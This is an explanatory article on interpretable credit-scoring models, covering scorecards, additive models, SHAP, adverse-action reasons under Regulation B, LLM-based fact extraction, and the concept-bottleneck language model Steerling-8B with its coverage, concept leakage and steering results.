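One way to get such points is to fit a logistic regression to past loans and round its weights. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, give the formula as

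p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d

Here p is the risk of default, the x's are the applicant's d factors, the β's are the fitted weights, and z is the log-odds. If the weight for late payments were 0.35, each extra late payment would multiply the odds of default by exp(0.35), or about 1.42, whatever the values of the other factors.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says that rounding a model's points to whole numbers tends to make it less accurate. Rudin describes RiskSLIM, a program that searches directly for the best whole-number points. It minimises the model's prediction error plus a penalty λ for each factor used, so λ sets how much accuracy the lender would give up to use one factor fewer.

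A single weight per factor is often too crude, because going from no late payments to one may matter more than going from four to five. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

z = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

A scorecard is a simple additive model in which every curve is a step function. For the example applicant, an additive model might start at −2.9 and add 0.2 for income, 0.5 for debt, 0.7 for late payments and 0.1 for time in the job. The total is z = −1.4, or a risk of about 20%, and the four additions are the explanation for that risk.

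The explainable boosting machine, which Nori and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns the curves from data. It fits a very small decision tree to one factor, adds a fraction of the result to that factor's curve, and moves on to the next factor to correct some of the remaining error. It may cycle through the factors thousands of times. Ordinary boosted trees work similarly, but each tree can mix several factors, so nobody can separate the result into one curve per factor.

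Some additive models also include terms for pairs of factors, f(x₁, x₂), to capture cases where two problems together are worse than their sum. These terms bring back part of the difficulty of dividing a refusal among factors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which a short credit history and high use of credit limits add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 on their own and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either problem in the notice, a mismatch that cannot occur without pair terms.

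Pair terms are also easy to misread, because each is only a correction that the model adds to the separate curves for two features. In data from the American lender LendingClub, Schwartz and colleagues found a pair term that seemed to make people with small loans and high incomes riskier than people with large loans and low incomes, which they call contrary to basic financial reasoning. But the separate curves for loan size and income both ran in the expected direction, and the pair term's chart alone does not show that the model rated such people as riskier overall. Leaving out all nine pair terms they tried lowered F1, a measure that combines how many defaulters a model catches with how often its warnings are right, by at most 0.4%, so a lender with similar data could reasonably do without them.

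### Which reason comes first

To turn points into reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points with what other people scored. Suppose the averages were:

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the passing score | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Debt ratio | 35 | 45 | 10 | 65 | 30 |
| Late payments | 20 | 45 | 25 | 47 | 27 |
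| Time in job | 25 | 28 | 3 | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 163 | 43 | 197 | 77 |

The applicant compared worst with people who only just passed on late payments, whereas the debt ratio was the biggest gap between the applicant and everyone. Those who only just passed also had fairly heavy debts, so debt does little to explain why they got a loan and the applicant did not.

Regulation B allows both comparisons, according to comment 9(b)(2)-5 in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender may calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or while using it. Lenders may also use other methods that produce similar results, which gives them considerable latitude when the two approved methods disagree. In this example, a notice with two reasons would name debt and late payments under either method, but if it gave only one reason, that reason would depend on which method the lender chose.

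*Navigating Disagreement* argues for comparing applicants with a reference close to the passing score. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and is partly meant to show people where they fell short of qualifying. A comparison with very strong applicants does this less well. Nair and colleagues' example for Wells Fargo used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor, although their method also permits a reference at the boundary between approval and refusal.

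The example scorecard supports this argument. The applicant is 40 points short. Cutting debt payments from 1,280 to just under 1,120 a month would add only 15 points, and they would have to fall below 480 to close the gap on their own. If the applicant instead pays everything on time for a year, the late payments no longer count, which adds 35 points, and time in the job passes two years, which adds 10, bringing the total to 165. An applicant told that debt was the main reason would probably try to reduce it, which is harder. The lender can use the table to identify the easier route, provided it still uses the same scorecard a year later.

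### Rudin's argument

Rudin's essay is the best-known case for using models like these whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life. Rudin argues that a simpler model built to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box in every case, the lender could use it instead. If it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which.

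A stand-in that agrees almost perfectly with the original model may still use different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could reproduce the scores even though it used race and COMPAS did not.

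This reasoning is strongest against simple copies of a model, which FinRegLab also rejects. It is weaker against SHAP because SHAP runs the original model and only has to identify the main factors for an American notice. Rudin's objection that explanations often leave out too much matters more under European law, where applicants can ask how the lender used their data.

Rudin makes two practical points that apply to lending whatever one thinks of SHAP. The first is that people often have to combine a score with information the model never received. An analyst reading the example applicant's note can see that the scorecard gives no points for it, and so can weigh it without counting anything twice. With a black box, the analyst would have to guess whether the score already reflected the note. The second is that longer forms are more likely to contain mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries,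 and if people mistype 1% of entries, well over half of the forms contain an error. At the same rate, only about 10% of forms with ten entries would (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

The argument depends on Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful factors. Rudin cites a 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit scoring company, in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well on FICO's data, and an additive model won a special prize. Rudin had seen something similar when predicting electrical failures in New York's manholes. Changing the algorithm on the same data changed performance by at most 1%, but a model the team could understand let them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors helped much more.

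### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. Data from a limited number of past loans rarely single out one best model. *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film about conflicting accounts of one crime, gave its name to this situation, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the term's use in modelling to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001. Following the definition in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), the Rashomon set contains every model f whose loss L, or prediction error, satisfies

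L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(best)

If the best model has a loss of 0.400 and the tolerance ε is 1%, every model with a loss of up to 0.404 belongs to the set. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes at least one model simple enough for people to follow. This is a reason to search for one, though Rudin admits the search can be computationally hard.

Because many models can predict equally well, the reasons for a refusal depend on which good model the lender happened to choose. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports an experiment with 10,000 simulated credit scores, calculated from a known formula with four factors, including delinquencies and credit use. Several black-box models learned to predict the scores with low error, but SHAP gave different explanations for them, and even the order of the factors could differ. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy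 AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with four models that performed almost identically.

Transparent models have this problem too. People with heavy debts often pay late, so another scorecard could give more points for low debt and fewer for punctual payment and predict defaults equally well. It might also refuse the example applicant, with debt clearly ranked as the first reason under either reference group. Both lenders would be telling the truth, because comment 9(b)(2)-2 requires them to give the factors they actually scored. The reason in the notice describes how the lender's model scored the applicant and is not a finding about why people default.

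Rudin sees the choice as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. A lender could also pick the model with the least awkward reasons, and every notice it then sent would be accurate. To detect this, an examiner would have to ask which other models the lender had considered and why it had rejected them. The choice can also hurt applicants. The example applicant who pays on time for a year may find that the lender has refitted its scorecard and now gives the points for something else.

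### The cost in accuracy

Researchers usually compare credit models by their AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose two people defaulted, with predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three repaid, with predicted risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. The model ordered five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Its one mistake was giving the defaulter at 12% a lower risk than the repayer at 20%.

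Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on LendingClub loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from then until the end of 2018. With all the available factors, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.665, the boosted-tree model XGBoost 0.669 and an explainable boosting machine 0.674. They then ranked the 86 factors with SHAP and trained new transparent models on the top-ranked ones. Using more than ten factors hardly improved performance. In this design, an error in the SHAP ranking might lead the lender to include a less useful factor, but it cannot make a notice false, because the reasons come from the final model's own curves.

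This is good evidence that transparency did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. It is weaker evidence about lending in general, because the researchers did not tune their models extensively and the black box barely beat logistic regression, so there was little accuracy to lose. Some of the highest-ranked factors would also be uncomfortable to put in a notice, such as living in New York State or leaving the length of employment blank. The applicant's FICO score, which another company calculates from the credit file, also ranks near the top. An additive model can show exactly how much that score counted against someone but not what in the credit file had lowered it.

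Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a larger gap. On 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. This means that the network correctly ranked about 58 more of every 1,000 pairs of defaulters and non-defaulters. That could give a lender a noticeable number of better decisions, but AUC does not show how many. It covers the whole range of risk, while the lender's losses depend mostly on people near the passing score. In Pratama and Tseng's comparison, a combined model also did better than logistic regression.

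Both studies used logistic regression, the simplest model available, as their transparent model, so they show what a lender gives up by using only linear weights. An additive model might recover part of the difference, but Alcarva compared logistic regression only with boosted trees and a neural network.

Alcarva also measured fairness with the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the approval rate of a disadvantaged group by that of everyone else. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network, although neither used sensitive attributes as inputs. One correction during training raised the ratio to 0.84 and still left an AUC of 0.765. A corrected black box can therefore be both fairer and more accurate than an uncorrected transparent model. A transparent model can treat a group badly, but it lets the lender find the factor responsible.

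Stratyfy, which sells transparent models to lenders, conceded a "real tradeoff" in AUC in an interview in Consumer Reports' *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models*, but called it small and worth accepting. However, Schwartz and colleagues cite research estimating that machine learning could cut banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. That gives banks a strong incentive to pursue even modest gains in accuracy.

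Rudin proposed that regulators forbid black boxes in some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. This suits lending better because the evidence varies so much between datasets. An examiner could then see whether using an interpretable model would reduce AUC by 0.06 or not at all, and whether the lender had tried an additive model. According to Schwartz and colleagues' summary, the European Banking Authority already recommends that banks avoid overly complex models for determining capital when simpler ones give similar results.

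### Using a language model to extract facts

These comparisons all concern tables of numbers. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that language models have made Rudin's advice out of date, because nobody can replace one with a decision tree. A decision tree can't replace the language model for reading the example applicant's note, but a scorecard can still assess all the rest of the file.

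Leonelli proposes the Glassbox Framework, in which a language model reads documents and a Bayesian network does the reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable showing how its probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Experts and legal authorities decide what goes into the network before anyone uses it. The language model only proposes values for the variables and, optionally, puts the result into words at the end.

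In Leonelli's worked example, someone applies for a welfare benefit. The language model reports with high confidence that the applicant is unemployed, but it also finds weak signs of regular income. The network includes a link between employment and income, so it flags the conflict and sends the language model back to look at evidence such as bank statements and employer references. The second reading finds no income. The network then gives an 87% probability of eligibility and a probability for each condition, such as 91% for unemployment. An applicant who disagrees can dispute one condition and the evidence for it.

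The network does not accept the language model's answers as certain. Suppose that 20% of loan applicants with a gap in their income really have unstable earnings. The lender tests the language model on notes whose true answer it knows, and finds that the model reports "unstable" for 60% of the unstable cases and 15% of the stable ones. That report is therefore four times as likely when earnings really are unstable:

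odds = (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.60 / 0.15) = 1, or a probability of 50%

A system that treated the report as fact would use 100%. Leonelli would like to derive the ratio of four from the language model's token probabilities but acknowledges that nobody has worked out when this is valid. Testing on labelled notes is slower but avoids that problem.

Leonelli has not tested the framework, and its weak point is the reading step. If the language model systematically misses certain phrases, even a sound network will produce wrong answers, and its structure will not reveal the error. The consistency check catches only values that contradict one another, so it could miss a payslip misread as 2,300 instead of 3,200. By Rudin's arithmetic, if a language model misreads 1% of values independently and each decision uses ten values, about one application in ten will contain a mistake.

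Leonelli also warns that orderly records can give a wrong conclusion more authority than it deserves. A lender can reduce this risk by storing the passage each value was extracted from and letting the applicant correct the values before the decision. In the example, an applicant who saw "monthly income: 2,300" would spot the error.

The reasons for a notice are harder to draw from a Bayesian network than from a scorecard. Every step of the network's calculation is visible, but the effect of one variable can depend on others, so the lender still needs a rule for choosing the principal reasons.

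### When the extracted feature is a judgement

Suppose the lender adds a fifth factor to the scorecard, "convincing explanation of income gap", and keeps the passing score at 160. The language model reads the note and answers yes or no. A yes adds 45 points and a no adds none. The example applicant has 120 points from the other factors, so they get the loan with 165 points if the model answers yes and are refused with 120 if it answers no.

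The scorecard is as transparent as before, but the decision now depends on an answer produced by a model with seven billion weights. As with the rating "income stability: low", a notice that named only this factor would not tell the applicant whether the cause was a missing date, poor spelling or the mention of a sick parent. Someone writing in a second language might lose the 45 points through phrasing alone, and the scorecard would not show it.

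The values a language model extracts differ in how far anyone can verify them:

| Extracted value | How someone can check it |
|---|---|
| Monthly income: 3,200 | Compare it with the payslip |
| Gap in income: March to June | Compare it with the note and bank statements |
| Explanation of the gap: convincing | Ask another reader, who may disagree |

A cautious lender would let the language model supply only values that a person can confirm from a document, such as dates and income. This loses some of what made the note interesting. The lender could leave the remaining judgement, such as whether the note is convincing, to an analyst, and the notice would then have to reflect what the analyst reviewed. The analyst's judgement isn't transparent either, but an examiner can at least question the analyst and compare the answer with the file.

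The lender can often replace the judgement with narrower questions, such as whether the note gives dates for the gap, whether a document supports it and whether the income has resumed. Each answer could carry its own points, once the lender has checked against past loans that it helps to predict default. The lender could then give "no document supporting the gap in income" as a reason in the notice, which the applicant can dispute or put right. In Europe the questions must avoid the cause of the gap, because of the ban on using health data.

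### Wording the notice

Writing the notice is easier for a language model when a scorecard made the decision, because the lender can give the model the exact reasons and shortfalls. The lender still has to check the text for errors like Phi-2's.

The language model can also do more than word the reasons. In the design by Quirini and colleagues, it also checks each decision against the bank's policies and the law, and can flag a decision for revision or escalation. A later version would use patterns in the language model's justifications to adjust eligibility rules and thresholds. At that point the language model influences who gets a loan, even though the scoring system still issues the decision. The lender would have to record each flag and what followed, since either might contain the true reason for a refusal.

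Editing the list of reasons creates a separate risk, even when no language model is involved. Stratyfy told Consumer Reports that its software lets lenders focus on factors people can change, because telling someone to deal with a past bankruptcy is less useful. That focus is sensible for extra advice, but if the bankruptcy was a principal reason for the decision, comment 9(b)(2)-4 requires the lender to include it in the notice, even if the applicant can do little about it.

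### How far this meets the five requirements

With a scorecard or a small additive model, the reasons for a credit decision are as specific as the model's factors. "Two late payments in the past year" is much more specific than "low FICO score." As long as the inputs are right, the reasons are also accurate, because they come directly from the calculation that produced the decision. No after-the-fact method can guarantee that. It is also easier to include all the main reasons when the model has only four or ten factors. A model with 86 curves and many pair terms would lose much of this advantage.

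Applicants can understand the factors and challenge the data behind them. The lender can calculate what would have changed the result, though in the United States it does not have to tell the applicant. An examiner can check a refusal by redoing the calculation if the lender has kept the scorecard, the reference averages and the applicant's data.

Each extracted value needs its own assessment. A date or an income figure meets all five requirements if the lender keeps the source document and someone can check the value against it. The value "convincing explanation" is not specific enough and gives the applicant almost nothing to challenge. An examiner who reran the language model could confirm that it gives the same answer, but would not know what in the note produced it.

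## Language models that predict through named concepts

A scorecard can show how the rating "income stability: low" affected an applicant's score, but not how the language model reached that rating. A concept bottleneck puts the named factors inside the language model, as a layer of human-readable concepts that the prediction must pass through, so people can see how much each concept added to the answer. Guide Labs has taken the idea furthest with Steerling-8B, a language model it released in February 2026.

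### From classifiers to language models

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020 for classification. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, one part of the network turns an input x into scores for a list of named concepts c, and another part predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

In the original design, the answer is a weighted sum of the concept scores, which makes the last step a scorecard. For a loan, the network might score an application 0.9 for "high debt" and 0.8 for "late payments", multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. Every training example needs correct labels for both the concepts and the answer, and training penalises errors in both.

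This is hard to extend to a model that generates text. Steerling-8B chooses each token from about 100,000, and no list of named concepts determines whether the next one should be "and" or a comma. In 2024 a group that included Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, added a channel of unlabelled concepts to capture whatever the named ones leave out. Steerling-8B uses the same approach with about eight billion weights. In August 2026, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* called it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

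### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs found no concept library broad enough for general text, so it built one with a system called Atlas. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with words or phrases. This produced about 14 million different tags. Software then grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog." A language model named each coherent group, and further rounds merged near-duplicates.

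The final list has 33,732 concepts. Science accounts for 38% of them, the social sciences for 15% and medicine for 8%. The list also includes about 80 labels for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups, which a fair-lending examiner would want to see. Guide Labs trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it over about 11 billion passages.

The labels are fairly imprecise. On passages that the labelling model had not seen, a language model acting as judge rated its labels 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Guide Labs counted a 2, which means only a weak or tangential connection, as a success. Human raters scored matched samples from the pipeline about 0.4 points higher than the judge did. A missing label also doesn't mean a concept is absent, because nobody labelled absences.

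### The concept module

Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary stack of 32 layers. The new part, the concept module, sits between the last layer and the output. An ordinary model calculates the logit of a token y by multiplying each number in the final hidden state h by the matching number in a row of weights for that token, W_y, and adding the products. The concept module first splits h into three parts:

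h = named concepts + unlabelled concepts + leftover

The named part is a weighted sum:

named concepts = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ

Each Kᵢ is a list of 4,096 numbers that belongs to one concept and stays fixed after training. Each kᵢ is an activation between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from h. The unlabelled part has the same form, with 101,196 concepts that the model learns on its own. The leftover is the rest of h. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled ones.

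The output step only multiplies and adds, so the logit splits in the same way:

logit(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + leftover · W_y

Here the u's and U's are the activations and lists of the unlabelled concepts. A named concept contributes its activation times a weight, Kᵢ · W_y. For a given answer token, this weight is the same for every applicant and only the activation changes, just as a scorecard applies the same points table to everyone.

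The sum is always exact because the leftover is defined as whatever makes the parts add up to h. It would be exact even if every concept had the wrong name.

Madsen and colleagues use the word "residual" only for the leftover. An applicant can do no more with an unlabelled concept than with the leftover, so for credit decisions both belong in the residual, the part of the prediction that no named concept accounts for. The decomposition then becomes:

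logit = sum of named-concept contributions + residual

### A refusal broken into concepts

Suppose a model of this kind has read the example applicant's file and must answer "refuse" or "approve". The lender subtracts the logit of "approve" from that of "refuse" and gets these invented figures:

| Part | Activation | Fixed weight | Contribution to "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.75 | 1.2 | +0.9 |
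| Missed payments | 0.70 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Unstable work | 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Residual | | | +0.6 |
| Total | | | +2.4 |

If all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "refuse" is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.4)), or about 92%. The lender would naturally give high debt and missed payments as the reasons, because together they account for 1.6 of the 2.4.

But if the lender removes both contributions, 0.8 remains. "Refuse" still has a probability of about 69%, so the model still declines. The two reasons would be enough for a refusal on their own, but the refusal does not depend on them. Most of the remaining 0.8 is the residual, which is three times the size of "unstable work". If the residual counts as a principal reason, Regulation B requires the lender to state it, but the lender has no words to describe it.

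Removing a contribution is also different from changing the applicant's circumstances. If the applicant had less debt and no missed payments, the model would recalculate every activation and the residual from the new file. The residual might fall to −0.5, and adding the 0.2 for unstable work would give −0.3, an approval. As with SHAP, only rerunning the model on the changed data would show the new score.

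### How training gives the concepts their meaning

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that learns by filling in blanks. In training, Guide Labs replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model predicts the originals. The model works in blocks of 64 tokens. To fill in a blank, it can use text on both sides within the same block, but only earlier text from outside the block.

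The training minimises four penalties at once, with equal weights:

loss = text + concepts + reconstruction + independence

The text penalty is for wrong guesses about the hidden tokens. The concept penalty is for activations that don't match the labels. Since a label applies to a whole passage, the training combines the activations k_t of the hidden tokens in it:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

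If three hidden tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 for "debt", the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 68%. One strong activation on any token is enough to satisfy the label.

The reconstruction penalty trains the unlabelled concepts to match the part of h that the correct named concepts leave out, which shrinks the leftover. The independence penalty discourages the unlabelled concepts from varying with the named ones. Without it, both kinds of concept could contain information about debt, and the figure for "high debt" would understate debt's influence. Training also removes the leftover at random, 30% of the time in the later stages, so that the model learns not to rely on it.

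The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens. A further run on 150 billion tokens fixed several weaknesses, including poor mathematics and a weak response to changes in the concepts.

### Why masking helps

When a lender blanks out the note to measure its effect, an ordinary model may react to the damaged text itself. Steerling-8B has worked with hidden tokens throughout its training, which makes "no information here" a familiar state. Guide Labs kept masking the user's text even while training the model to follow instructions, so that this would remain true of requests as well as ordinary documents. The effect of the note is then:

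effect = logit with the note − logit with the note masked

Masking a word hides it from the model, which is different from the applicant never having written it. If the lender masks "two" in "two late payments", the model may fill the gap with a typical number. Comparing the predictions with and without the mask therefore measures the effect of that word, but not what the model would predict for an applicant with no late payments.

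### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes it meet five conditions for a particular kind of explanation:

| Condition | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output | "High debt" itself adds 0.9 |
| Agreement | The stated contributions predict what happens when someone changes a concept, within a set tolerance | Removing "high debt" lowers the total by 0.9 |
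| Validity | The changes used as tests are ones that training prepared the model for | A masked note is a familiar input |
| Interpretation | Each name accurately describes what its concept encodes | "High debt" responds to debt and nothing else |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Named concepts supply 1.8 of the 2.4 |

Nativeness and agreement follow from the structure of Steerling-8B's output step, as long as the change is made at that step. The other conditions depend on the results of training, so evidence is needed to show that they hold.

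The definition sets no minimum for coverage. A model whose concepts explained 20% of each prediction could qualify if its developer chose 20% as the threshold. Madsen and colleagues also say explicitly that they don't claim people can understand the whole model, only that it can be used to answer certain questions about its outputs.

### What the design costs in ability

Guide Labs trained a series of models with and without the concept module to test whether it makes them worse. Some predicted the next token and others filled in blanks. Their backbones, the networks without the module, ranged from about 10 million weights to a few billion. For each amount of computing, the researchers looked for the model size with the lowest loss on unseen text. They concluded that the module makes a model worse by a small, fixed amount, regardless of scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling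 Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had reached the same conclusion from fewer experiments and called the effect a "fixed tax". The module's share of the weights falls from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

Madsen and colleagues then fitted a standard formula to the small models:

loss = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other terms are constants estimated from the data. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. This is a good prediction for such a large extrapolation, since the largest of the small runs with concepts used about 1/250 as much computing. But Guide Labs doesn't report results for an otherwise identical eight-billion-weight model without the module, so the module's effect on loss at that size is an estimate.

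The comparison with other developers' models is less flattering. These are average scores on standard tests:

| Model | Before instruction training (7 tests) | After instruction training (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Madsen and colleagues fairly stress this efficiency. But a lender would want the version that follows instructions, and after instruction training Steerling-8B trails the average of the five others by almost 12 points. LLaDA, which also learns by filling in blanks but has no concept module, is 21 points ahead of Steerling-8B, although differences in data and computing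 could explain much of that gap.

These rivals date from 2023 to early 2025. The instruction-trained Steerling-8B solved 49% of a set of school-level maths problems and scored 45% on a broad multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Cammarata's findings about neurons covered models with trillions of weights, more than a hundred times as many as Steerling-8B. A small model might be good enough to sort short notes into categories, but a lender who wants help with long financial documents would give up a great deal of capability by using one.

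### How much of a prediction passes through concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, puts the share of each prediction that comes from the concept module at over 84%. Madsen and colleagues report 87.6% for the model before instruction training and 89.3% after it. They calculate the share from the sizes of the three parts, ignoring plus and minus signs:

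share = (|named| + |unlabelled|) / (|named| + |unlabelled| + |leftover|)

These figures count unlabelled concepts as well as named ones, so they do not mean that 89% of a prediction has a readable explanation.

Ignoring the signs can also hide how much the leftover matters. Suppose the named concepts add 2.5 to a logit, the unlabelled ones subtract 2.0, and the leftover adds 0.5. The concepts' share is then 4.5 / 5.0, or 90%, even though the leftover equals half of the net total of 1.0.

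The published share is also hard to apply to a refusal, because it measures one token's logit and a refusal depends on the difference between two. For example, the concepts might add 9.0 to the logits of both "refuse" and "approve", while the leftover adds 1.4 to "refuse" and 0.6 to "approve". The concepts would supply 87% of the first logit and 94% of the second, but the whole difference of 0.8 would come from the leftover. A lender would have to calculate the concepts' share of that difference.

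Removing the leftover from Guide Labs' finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. But when the researchers trained a model of about 1.5 billion weights without any leftover, its score on one of the tests, HellaSwag, levelled off at 31% instead of 36%, and its predictions of text were clearly worse. The likely explanation for the difference is that the finished model had the leftover for most of its training and was trained without it only some of the time. Ismail and colleagues' formula from December 2025 had no leftover term, but the later design included one because the loss of ability without it was too large.

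A lender could therefore switch off the leftover when the model makes a decision and perhaps lose little accuracy. If the lender also switched off the unlabelled concepts, only named concepts would remain as reasons. That is a much stricter limit, and the lender would have to test whether the model's predictions were still useful.

### Whether the names fit

To test its labels, Guide Labs sampled 100 concepts and listed the words that appeared unusually often in passages carrying each label. Nine people saw only these words. They judged that 55% of the lists formed a recognisable concept, 17% were incoherent and the rest were in between. They also wrote their own names for the lists.

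In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's classification | 2.08 |

The language model's names were at least as good as the ones people wrote. This shows that Atlas's concept names are reasonable, but not that the concepts in Steerling-8B match their names, because the word lists came from the labelled text and not from Steerling-8B's activations.

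Most of the evidence about the model itself comes from automatic checks. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept most strongly promotes, and the average score was 3.81 out of 5. According to Guide Labs, Steerling-8B detects known concepts in unseen text with an AUC of 96.2%, so a passage with a given label nearly always gets a higher activation than one without it. The labels in that test probably came from Atlas too. If so, any consistent mistakes by Atlas would not lower the score.

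Even an accurately detected concept may not give a true reason for a credit decision. Atlas mostly labels what a passage is about. "I have never missed a payment" and "I missed two payments" are both about missed payments, so the same concept could be active for both. A lender could not safely turn that concept into the reason "delinquent past or present credit obligations" without checking the file.

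A related problem is that the labels may describe the model's reply rather than the reasons for its decision. During instruction training, Guide Labs applied the concept penalty only to the reply, so the activations came to reflect what the model is writing. When it writes "refuse", the most active concept might be something like "loan rejection", which would correctly label the answer without explaining it. If the model instead writes a paragraph about the applicant's debts, "high debt" might be active because the paragraph is about debt, even if something else caused the refusal. The decomposition would then explain the model's choice of words but not its decision. Guide Labs' published tests do not establish how often this would happen with a loan application.

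### Concept leakage

A concept can also encode information that its name does not cover, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. Its numerical contribution would be correct, and removing the concept would have exactly the predicted effect, but the name would describe only part of what the concept encodes.

In lending, leakage could hide the facts an examiner is looking for. The concept "unstable work" might have an activation of 0.25 for most applicants with a gap in income and 0.40 for those who also write about caring for a child. The notice would cite unstable work, but the extra 0.15 would come from the mention of childcare, which may be closely related to the applicant's sex. The "demographic reference" concepts could remain inactive.

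Training encourages leakage because the model predicts text better if it can pack extra information into an activation. To counter this, Koh and colleagues trained the concept scores separately and gave the rest of the network the correct labels. Guide Labs did this only in part. At first it always replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels. It reduced this to half the time during the main run and to none by the end of the last run before instruction training, because no correct labels exist when the model is in use.

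Some evidence suggests that this gradual approach helped. In a smaller experiment, the match between concepts and the tokens they promote scored about 2.6 out of 5 when the frequency was lowered to zero early, compared with 3.7 when it stayed at half. In the full model, the match rose slightly after the correct labels were gone, from 3.73 to 3.77. But the score reflects only which tokens a concept promotes, so it could not show that "unstable work" had also begun to respond to childcare.

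*Steerling-8B*, a short post on the forum GreaterWrong with the same title as the release announcement, makes a broader objection. It argues that training a model to make its internal labels look right could produce a model that appears interpretable even though its concepts don't affect its decisions. This goes too far, since every active named concept feeds directly into the logits. The objection is more convincing as a warning about leakage, because people may trust a concept that looks right and never test what else it responds to.

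Named and unlabelled concepts also overlapped more after instruction training, which produces the version a lender would use. The independence measure, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86. Part of the 0.6 residual in the example could therefore be about debt or missed payments, in which case the figures for those concepts would be too low.

### Changing a decision through its concepts

If the concepts really drive the output, people should be able to control the model by changing them. This is called steering. Guide Labs' method adds a concept's list of numbers to the hidden states in the later layers:

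h ← h + γ × K / ‖K‖

K is the concept's list, dividing by ‖K‖ gives it a standard length, and γ sets the strength and direction of the push.

Guide Labs tested steering on 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for writing quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. Extra training on steered text helped raise the scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Steering therefore influences what the model writes about but makes the writing somewhat less fluent.

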